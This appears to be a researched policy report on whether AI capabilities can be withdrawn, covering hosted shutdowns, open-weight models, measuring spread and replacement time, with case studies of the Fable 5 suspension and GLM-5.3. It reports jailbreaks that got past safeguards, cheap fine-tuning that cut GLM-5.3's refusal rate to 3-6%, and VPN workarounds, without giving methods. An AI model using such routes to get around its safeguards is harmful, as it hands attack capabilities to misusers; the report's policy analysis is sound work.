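# Can AI capabilities be withdrawn once they are widely available?

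## What it means to withdraw an AI capability

Withdrawing an AI capability means deliberately taking away something people can already do with AI. A company can switch off a model it runs for customers, a website can delete model files it used to offer for download, and a government can ban the use of a model. By the time anyone does this, users have come to depend on the model, and some may have copies of it. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both American and Chinese authorities signalled in July 2026 that they might restrict models anyone can download.

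### Models, weights and copies

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by calculating with a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on examples. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. For example, a phone can translate a menu without a signal if it stores the weights of a small translation model.

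A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet. Someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser receives answers but never the weights, so OpenAI can end the service when it chooses. Anyone may download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Hugging Face, whose website is the central library for such models, used one in July 2026 after a break-in on its systems. Its staff ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own hardware to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to the company, which Uren quotes, the job took hours rather than the days it would usually take.

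Most of these models are not fully open-source, although people often call them that. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot easily reproduce it from scratch.

A derivative is a model made from another by further training, compression, merging or training on its outputs. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model also builds on Qwen, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Other people make derivatives to remove safeguards, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of these, according to the Centre for Future Generations'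 *Can open weight models ever be safe*.

Some derivatives stay on the original provider's servers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune (train further for their own purposes) through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI hosts the altered model and can switch it off together with the original.

Distillation produces a derivative without access to the weights. A developer puts many questions to an existing model and trains a new one on the answers, which gives the new model some of the same abilities. A shop might collect a large model's replies to its customers and train a small, cheap model to answer in the same way. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of doing this covertly to American models on an industrial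 scale. Uren is not convinced that distillation explains the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, and neither is Dean Ball of OpenAI, even though OpenAI has more grounds for complaint than most companies. How heavily imitators depend on distillation matters for withdrawal, because switching off a hosted model also cuts off their supply of answers. Imitators who don't depend heavily on it will reach the same abilities anyway.

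### The model and the capability

A model is a file or a service, whereas a capability is what people can do with it. Someone can have access to a model without being able to use it for a particular task, as Hugging Face found after a break-in. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the work involved sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face then got the capability from a different model.

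The same capability can also exist in several models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight and hosted models on 70 short hacking tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. If Anthropic had switched off Opus 4.6 that summer, anyone with suitable hardware could still have carried out most of the same tasks using GLM-5.2. Conversely, a person may have the weights of a very large model but no machine that can run it. A withdrawal proposal therefore needs to name both the product and the ability it aims to remove.

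### Four places where a capability survives

After a withdrawal, a capability can remain in a running service, in copies of the weights, in derivative models, or in the knowledge, data and computing power needed to rebuild it. The common kinds of withdrawal affect some of these much more than others.

| Kind of withdrawal | Running service | Copies of the weights | Derivatives | Means of rebuilding |
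|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider switches off a hosted model | Ends | The provider keeps its own; any stolen copies stay out | Those on the provider's servers end; distilled models stay | Remain |
| Websites delete published weights | Other companies may go on running the model | New downloads become harder; existing copies stay | Stay, unless websites delete them too | Remain |
| A government bans use of a model | Ends within its territory | Law-abiding holders stop using them | Depends on how the ban defines them | Remain |
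| A government restricts chips or training | Continues on existing hardware | Stay | Existing ones stay; large new ones become harder to make | Become scarcer |

Switching off a hosted model works cleanly because the provider normally holds every copy, which is true only while the weights are secure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Because the provider keeps its own copy, it can also switch the model back on as quickly as it switched it off.

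Measures against a particular model barely affect the means of rebuilding it, because researchers keep their knowledge and the chips keep running. Restrictions on chips or training do affect those means, but they leave every existing copy working. A government that wanted to reach all four places would need several measures at once.

### Four degrees of success

Few withdrawals will remove a capability altogether, so this section defines three lesser results alongside disappearance. Disappearance means that nobody can still use the capability. Rarity means that most people who had it lose it or give it up, although a determined person can still find it. Confinement means that approved users keep it and everyone else loses it. Delay means that the capability is gone for a time, until another developer offers it or someone rebuilds it.

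Restricting an AI capability to certain users requires knowing who the users are. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

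Delay is the easiest of the four to quantify. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest hosted models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a provider switched off a leading model three months after releasing it, and open-weight developers kept the same pace, a downloadable model would match it one to four months later. A rival's hosted model might match it sooner. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that two hosted models made in April 2026.

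Much of the argument over published weights arises because people disagree about how complete a withdrawal must be to count as success. The usual starting point is a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which wrote that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights". A platform such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another and no single party is in control.

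Read strictly, NTIA's statement means that a developer cannot make a model disappear by its own action. It does not settle how many people would keep using the model after a withdrawal. Later in the same chapter, NTIA used softer words, calling published weights "difficult to 'un-release'". It also observed that a model's size affects how well take-down requests work, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses both disappearance and rarity. It says that nobody can roll back all existing copies, but that removal from the main platforms is a significant barrier to many casual misusers.

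The same distinction applies to the dispute over a possible American ban. The reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng but disagrees, arguing that a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. Both could be right, since Peng denies that the models would disappear and MacCarthy expects them to become rare.

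They disagree about who would still have access. MacCarthy argues that bad actors would need either a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights or a large cloud company to run them, and that US law reaches both. This argument is fairly strong for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but weaker for smaller ones, which people can download through BitTorrent and run on an ordinary computer. MacCarthy also concedes that offshore facilities are a gap that only cooperation with other countries, above all China, could close. How useful a ban is then depends on the harm. Making a model rare would prevent a good deal of casual fraud, but it would do much less against a well-funded group planning an attack, since such a group would still find a copy.

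### How far history can serve as evidence

Few AI capabilities have been completely withdrawn, so people on both sides argue from older technologies. Mustafa Suleyman, a prominent defender of the pessimistic view, argues in *The Coming Wave* that for technologies of general use "proliferation is the default". He grants some exceptions, such as the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, and Japan, which shut out the world for almost 300 years, but counts them as failures because none of them lasted. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that even temporary restraint can matter, and asks how long the long run is. Here too the disagreement is partly about degree. Suleyman shows that technologies are unlikely to disappear, but his examples leave open the possibility of delaying them, even for centuries.

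*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Maas argues that such decisions are easy to overlook. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but pay little attention to projects cancelled while still on paper, and later observers tend to assume that those projects could never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, many of which still need closer study.

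This is a good reason to doubt the claim that nobody has ever held back a useful technology. But it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts at restraint failed or went unrecorded. Maas also warns that conditions that helped in the past are weak or absent in AI, such as a single institution in charge and a long development path with no profitable product along the way.

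Many of the cases are decisions not to build a technology, rather than decisions to withdraw one already in use. Declining to build a technology involves only the means of building it, while withdrawing one also involves existing products, copies and users' habits. Collections of precedents often mix the two. Harrison's includes a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which ended before it released any particles, alongside Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations between 2011 and 2023 and the bans on CFCs (the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer). Only the German closures and the CFC bans are withdrawals, so they deserve more weight as evidence about AI models that people already use.

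*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments control physical things far more easily than knowledge or software. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Secrecy contributed less to this than one might expect, because leaked secrets could not be made secret again and a determined state could reach the same knowledge through its own research. Efforts to stop the spread therefore concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can find and count. Encryption is mostly mathematics and software, and American export controls probably slowed its spread but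 did not keep it from motivated users.

Model weights resemble the encryption software in this respect, and the chips that run them resemble the fissile material. Vermeer therefore advises caution about any policy that depends on controlling the distribution of weights. Vermeer also points out that the nuclear comparison is limited, because there may be no special hardware left to control if developers can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Vermeer chose the four technologies because influential people were already proposing them as analogies for AI, so they illustrate how control works or fails but cannot show how often it succeeds.

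Vermeer also draws on the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980. People can change a new technology cheaply, but by the time they can see its dangers, changing it has become difficult and expensive. American policy on open weights faced a version of this problem. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act. Yet NTIA also acknowledged that strong enough evidence might arrive only after the models had been released. A government that waits for such evidence may have no option left but withdrawal.

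## Measuring how far a capability has spread

Before attempting a withdrawal, a company or government needs to know how many people have the capability, where they get it and how soon another model could provide it. Downloads, mirror copies, derivatives, hosted use and use inside other products each measure only part of the spread, and all of them track the use and distribution of models rather than the capability itself. The model's hardware requirements also matter because they limit who can run a copy.

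### Downloads and mirror copies

Download counts are the easiest figures to obtain because a website that distributes weights can record every request for a file. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two US House committees reported in November 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading library of open models over the preceding year.

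This figure is a share of downloads, not of users. A company's test system may fetch the same file every night, which adds hundreds of downloads a year but no new users. But one download can also serve many people. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That is roughly 29 million exchanges a year, and Airbnb needed to download the weights only once.

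Download counts are more useful for judging whether to delete a model's files from a website, because they show how many new copies people are making each month and so how many a deletion might prevent. If most people who wanted the model downloaded it in the first few weeks, deleting it a year later would change little.

A mirror is a copy of a model's files on another website or a file-sharing network. Investigators can look for exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a different hash, so this search misses versions that somebody has compressed or trained further. It also misses every copy on a private machine. For example, IANS reports that a Chinese military project required an offline network running four Chinese companies' models, which no outside search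 could find.

A mirror count is a minimum. One working mirror shows that people can still get the model after the main website deletes it, but they may still be able to get it even if a search finds no mirrors.

### Derivatives

A developer who publishes a derivative on a model library can name the model it came from, so researchers can count a model's declared derivatives. This count can be too high, because one enthusiast may upload a dozen compressed versions of it, few of which anyone uses. It can also be far too low, because a company may keep its derivative private or sell it under a new name.

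Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, anyone counting declared derivatives of Moonshot's models would have missed a leading commercial product.

Even a complete list of derivatives would not show where a particular ability had spread. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that compressing a model can reduce its performance, and further training can weaken an ability or add one. Somebody has to test a derivative to find out whether it can still do what a government is worried about. The test may need repeating, since users sometimes discover ways to get more out of a model long after its release.

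### Use through hosting services

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. These companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so they know how much text each model processes. These token totals are the closest measure of actual use.

Hosting records do not cover customers who run a model themselves. As Solaiman and colleagues explain, someone who rents a cloud machine pays for time rather than per token, so the bill may not show which model the machine ran. People who own their hardware have no cloud bill, and outsiders have little or no way to monitor them.

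Spending is a poor substitute for these records. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, so neither would appear in those developers' sales figures. Prices also vary widely between models. AISI put the cost of a simulated attack exercise using 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Measured by spending, the DeepSeek run would count as about one seventieth of the Claude run, although both used the same number of tokens.

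The same weights can also behave differently on different hosts. In *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Govrin describes a 15-point difference in one GLM model's behaviour between two providers, and attributes it to the filters each had added. Govrin, who runs an AI company, does not name the test, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But filters can block particular tasks, as Hugging Face found after its break-in, so hosting figures may overstate how many people have the capability a withdrawal targets.

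### Use buried inside other products

When a company builds an open-weight model into its own product, its customers and the model's developer may not know. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party tried to find such use by asking companies directly. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash in July. They requested documents and briefings, and reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered where the models came from, how developers had trained them and how companies around the world acquire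 them.

The committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Besides the Qwen model in its guest assistant, Airbnb had a second one that summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash listed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, might take up to six months. A count of models would not show this difference in replacement time, which matters to anyone setting a deadline for withdrawal.

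The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Their public evidence for wide use is suggestive but incomplete. They chose the three companies as illustrations, so we cannot infer from them what share of American businesses use such models, and the 41% figure is not a count of American users. Some of the AI developers the committees consulted compete with the Chinese developers.

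The evidence that models are hard to trace is stronger. The chairmen point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. This can happen in a well-known product, as it did with Composer 2. The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was costly to remove but easier to locate.

To make such use visible, the committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A government could use the list to warn the businesses that a withdrawal would affect. This would work only if each supplier knew which models its own suppliers had used and declared them honestly. The list would also do little to reveal criminal use, because criminals can use tools that are not commercial products. For example, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions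 in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### Who can run a copy

Having the weights is useful only to someone with hardware that can load them. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for this purpose means its number of weights. A computer stores each parameter in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make one byte, so a rough formula gives the memory needed:

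memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers train many models with 16 or 32 bits per parameter. Users can then compress a model to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but can make its answers worse.

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Govrin gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, those take up 1.4 terabytes, 350 times as much as the smaller model.

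Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes around 20% more memory than storing it. Long documents can push this higher, because the model keeps intermediate results for all the text it is working on. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, these results take up 123 GB at the maximum text length, which adds about 30% to the memory needed for the weights at 8 bits.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights alone | With 20% extra | Hardware that could hold it |
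|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 4 | 4 GB | 4.8 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | 486 GB | One server with eight H100 chips |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 972 GB | More than one such server |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1.7 TB | About twelve H200 chips |

The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 GB and 141 GB of memory respectively. Solaiman and colleagues price an H200 at about $32,000, so twelve would cost $384,000, not counting the servers. A company, a university or a government can afford that. Most individuals can't, but they can rent the machines from a cloud company, which the authorities could approach. This supports MacCarthy's view that a ban could reach most users of the largest models.

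Hardware is a weaker barrier against harms that require only a few answers from a model. A person who wants one set of instructions can wait hours for a slow machine to produce it, whereas someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once needs far more computing power.

A large model may also have small derivatives. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the 8-billion-parameter version can run on a personal computer. Such a model will not match the original at everything, but it may be good enough for a particular task. Anyone estimating how many people could keep a capability after a withdrawal therefore has to test the derivatives as well as the original.

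Altering a large model can take more memory than running it. Retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 TB, about four times the size of its weights at 16 bits. But someone could change the model's behaviour with less memory by using methods that adjust only a small part of it.

### Replacement time

Replacement time is the time from the day a capability is withdrawn until another available model matches it. To measure it, testers choose tasks that represent the capability, record how well the withdrawn model does on them, and give the same tasks to other models until one matches that performance. If another available model already does when the capability is withdrawn, the replacement time is zero.

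Planners have to estimate a capability's spread in advance, usually from how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for hacking combines two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

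The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, but closer to the older GPT-5.2 across all subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI to assess the newer GLM-5.3.

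| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable hosted model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
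| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | The best hosted models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Two government institutes both estimated a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on hacking, so that figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI measures hacking differently, so its longer gap for GLM-5.3 does not necessarily mean that open-weight developers have fallen further behind. Together, the estimates suggest that open-weight models would replace most hosted capabilities within about half a year of the hosted model's release.

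### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The nearest thing to a real test of replacement time began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The public had never had the model, so this was not a withdrawal, but it raised the same question of how soon other people would get the capability elsewhere.

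On 14 August, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. This was a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

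The claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that both models are strong at building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. NIST provided some independent support in an assessment published on 17 September, which called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. That is a weaker claim than saying it equals Mythos Preview.

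Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up in every respect. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. Barry's estimate also suggests a remaining gap, because counting back six or seven months from August 2026 gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

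These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 caught up on building exploits but not on carrying out whole attacks. AISI had found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which was further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. The replacement time for Mythos Preview would then be just under five months for building exploits and longer for carrying out whole attacks. Someone who proposes to withdraw "hacking ability" needs to say which of these they mean.

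GLM-5.3 also shows why an average gap can be misleading. According to Axios, Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. A developer that targets one ability may reproduce it sooner than the average suggests, particularly if the ability is valuable enough to justify the expense.

After Z.ai published the model's weights, its safeguards were easy to bypass. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees reported that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

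Hardware was not much of a barrier either. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 160 GB. Running it requires a fifth more memory, for a total of 192 GB, which two H200 chips could hold. Even a model twice that size would fit on a single server with eight of them. An attacker could rent such a server, and so could a small company looking for flaws in its own software.

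## Switching off a hosted model

A company can withdraw a hosted model completely or in part. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a provider's options into five groups. It was written for companies that discover after release that a model is more dangerous than their tests had shown, and it does not cover open-weight models.

| Option | What the provider does | Main difficulty |
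|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only approved ones | The provider has to know who its users are |
| Limit use | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | A few answers may be enough to cause harm |
| Restrict features | Filters answers, shortens the text the model can handle, or stops customers fine-tuning it | Filters also block harmless requests |
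| Restrict purposes | Forbids high-stakes uses, or offers a version built for one narrow task | The provider has to know what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power or destroys the model | Products built on the model stop working |

A provider can combine these options. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, political operatives use a model to destabilise a small country's government. The provider caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits.

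O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder as customers came to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on either. Shutting down a model that already runs inside hospital or banking software could endanger people and might send customers to a competitor.

Two of the paper's assumptions did not hold when the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026. O'Brien and colleagues expected the provider to choose the remedy, using thresholds it had written in advance. They also treated blocking a group of users as a milder measure than a shutdown.

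### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. He then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

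Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic source, that at 1 p.m. Eastern time they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, whether in the United States or abroad, with no exception for Anthropic's own staff. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter.

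The letter took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties, though it did not order a general shutdown. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about whether they could have avoided the shutdown. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Anthropic source told Axios that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat. Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly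 approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Skipping that review was part of why the order was quick. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is also unsettled whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

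The models came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the exemption included those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could name the organisations that would use it. For the next few days, Mythos 5 was restricted to approved users rather than withdrawn from everyone.

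The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. General access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

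### Whether the shutdown removed a capability

Officials feared that the jailbreak gave the public access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Some reports, based on anonymous sources, say they also worried about a group linked to China. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced nothing people couldn't get elsewhere. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one public model with the same level of ability. By the end of June, after wider testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5.

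Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but there is some outside support for it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The government gave no details in its letter that would let anyone check its side.

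On this evidence, Anthropic is probably right about the flaws in the report. The replacement time for that ability was zero, so switching off Fable 5 took it away from nobody. It is harder to say whether a more skilled attacker could have used the same jailbreak to get something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

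The shutdown took away whatever Mythos 5 could do better than other models, from defenders as well as attackers. Approved partners went two weeks without the model. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss also set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. A withdrawal aimed at attackers can therefore hurt defenders more if the attackers only need abilities that older models already have.

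### What users did without Fable 5

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured how programmers responded to the suspension. On the code-sharing website GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request", and someone "merges" it into the project. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped. Hua used these records to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compare them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

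In those three days, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension only 0.9% did, and some of those may have contained code from before the shutdown. Most of the developers moved to the next model down, Opus 4.8, which was named in 74.6% of their pull requests.

The developers' work hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 4.8 before Fable 5's release. Hua suspects that Opus 4.8 could already do most of the tasks they gave it.

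This measure is crude, however. Over 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged within a week, so a better model could raise that share only slightly. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of pull requests were merged by the same developer who wrote them, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied. The developers had also had Fable 5 for just three days, which is too short to build a business around it. Losing a model after a year could do much more harm.

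After the suspension, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 again. Part of this drop probably comes from how Hua chose the group, since anyone who tried the new model in its first three days counted as a user. But Fable 5 had also changed by then. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after the first week. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

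The lasting result was therefore a restriction on features, one of the milder options in O'Brien and colleagues' framework. The government also began to act earlier, asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Holding a model back before its general release is less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because the public does not yet depend on it.

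### Italy's block of ChatGPT

A government can also block a hosted model in its own country while the model keeps running elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

OpenAI enforced the block by location, so users could easily get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Guides to using one for ChatGPT soon appeared online. A VPN would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5 during its suspension, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

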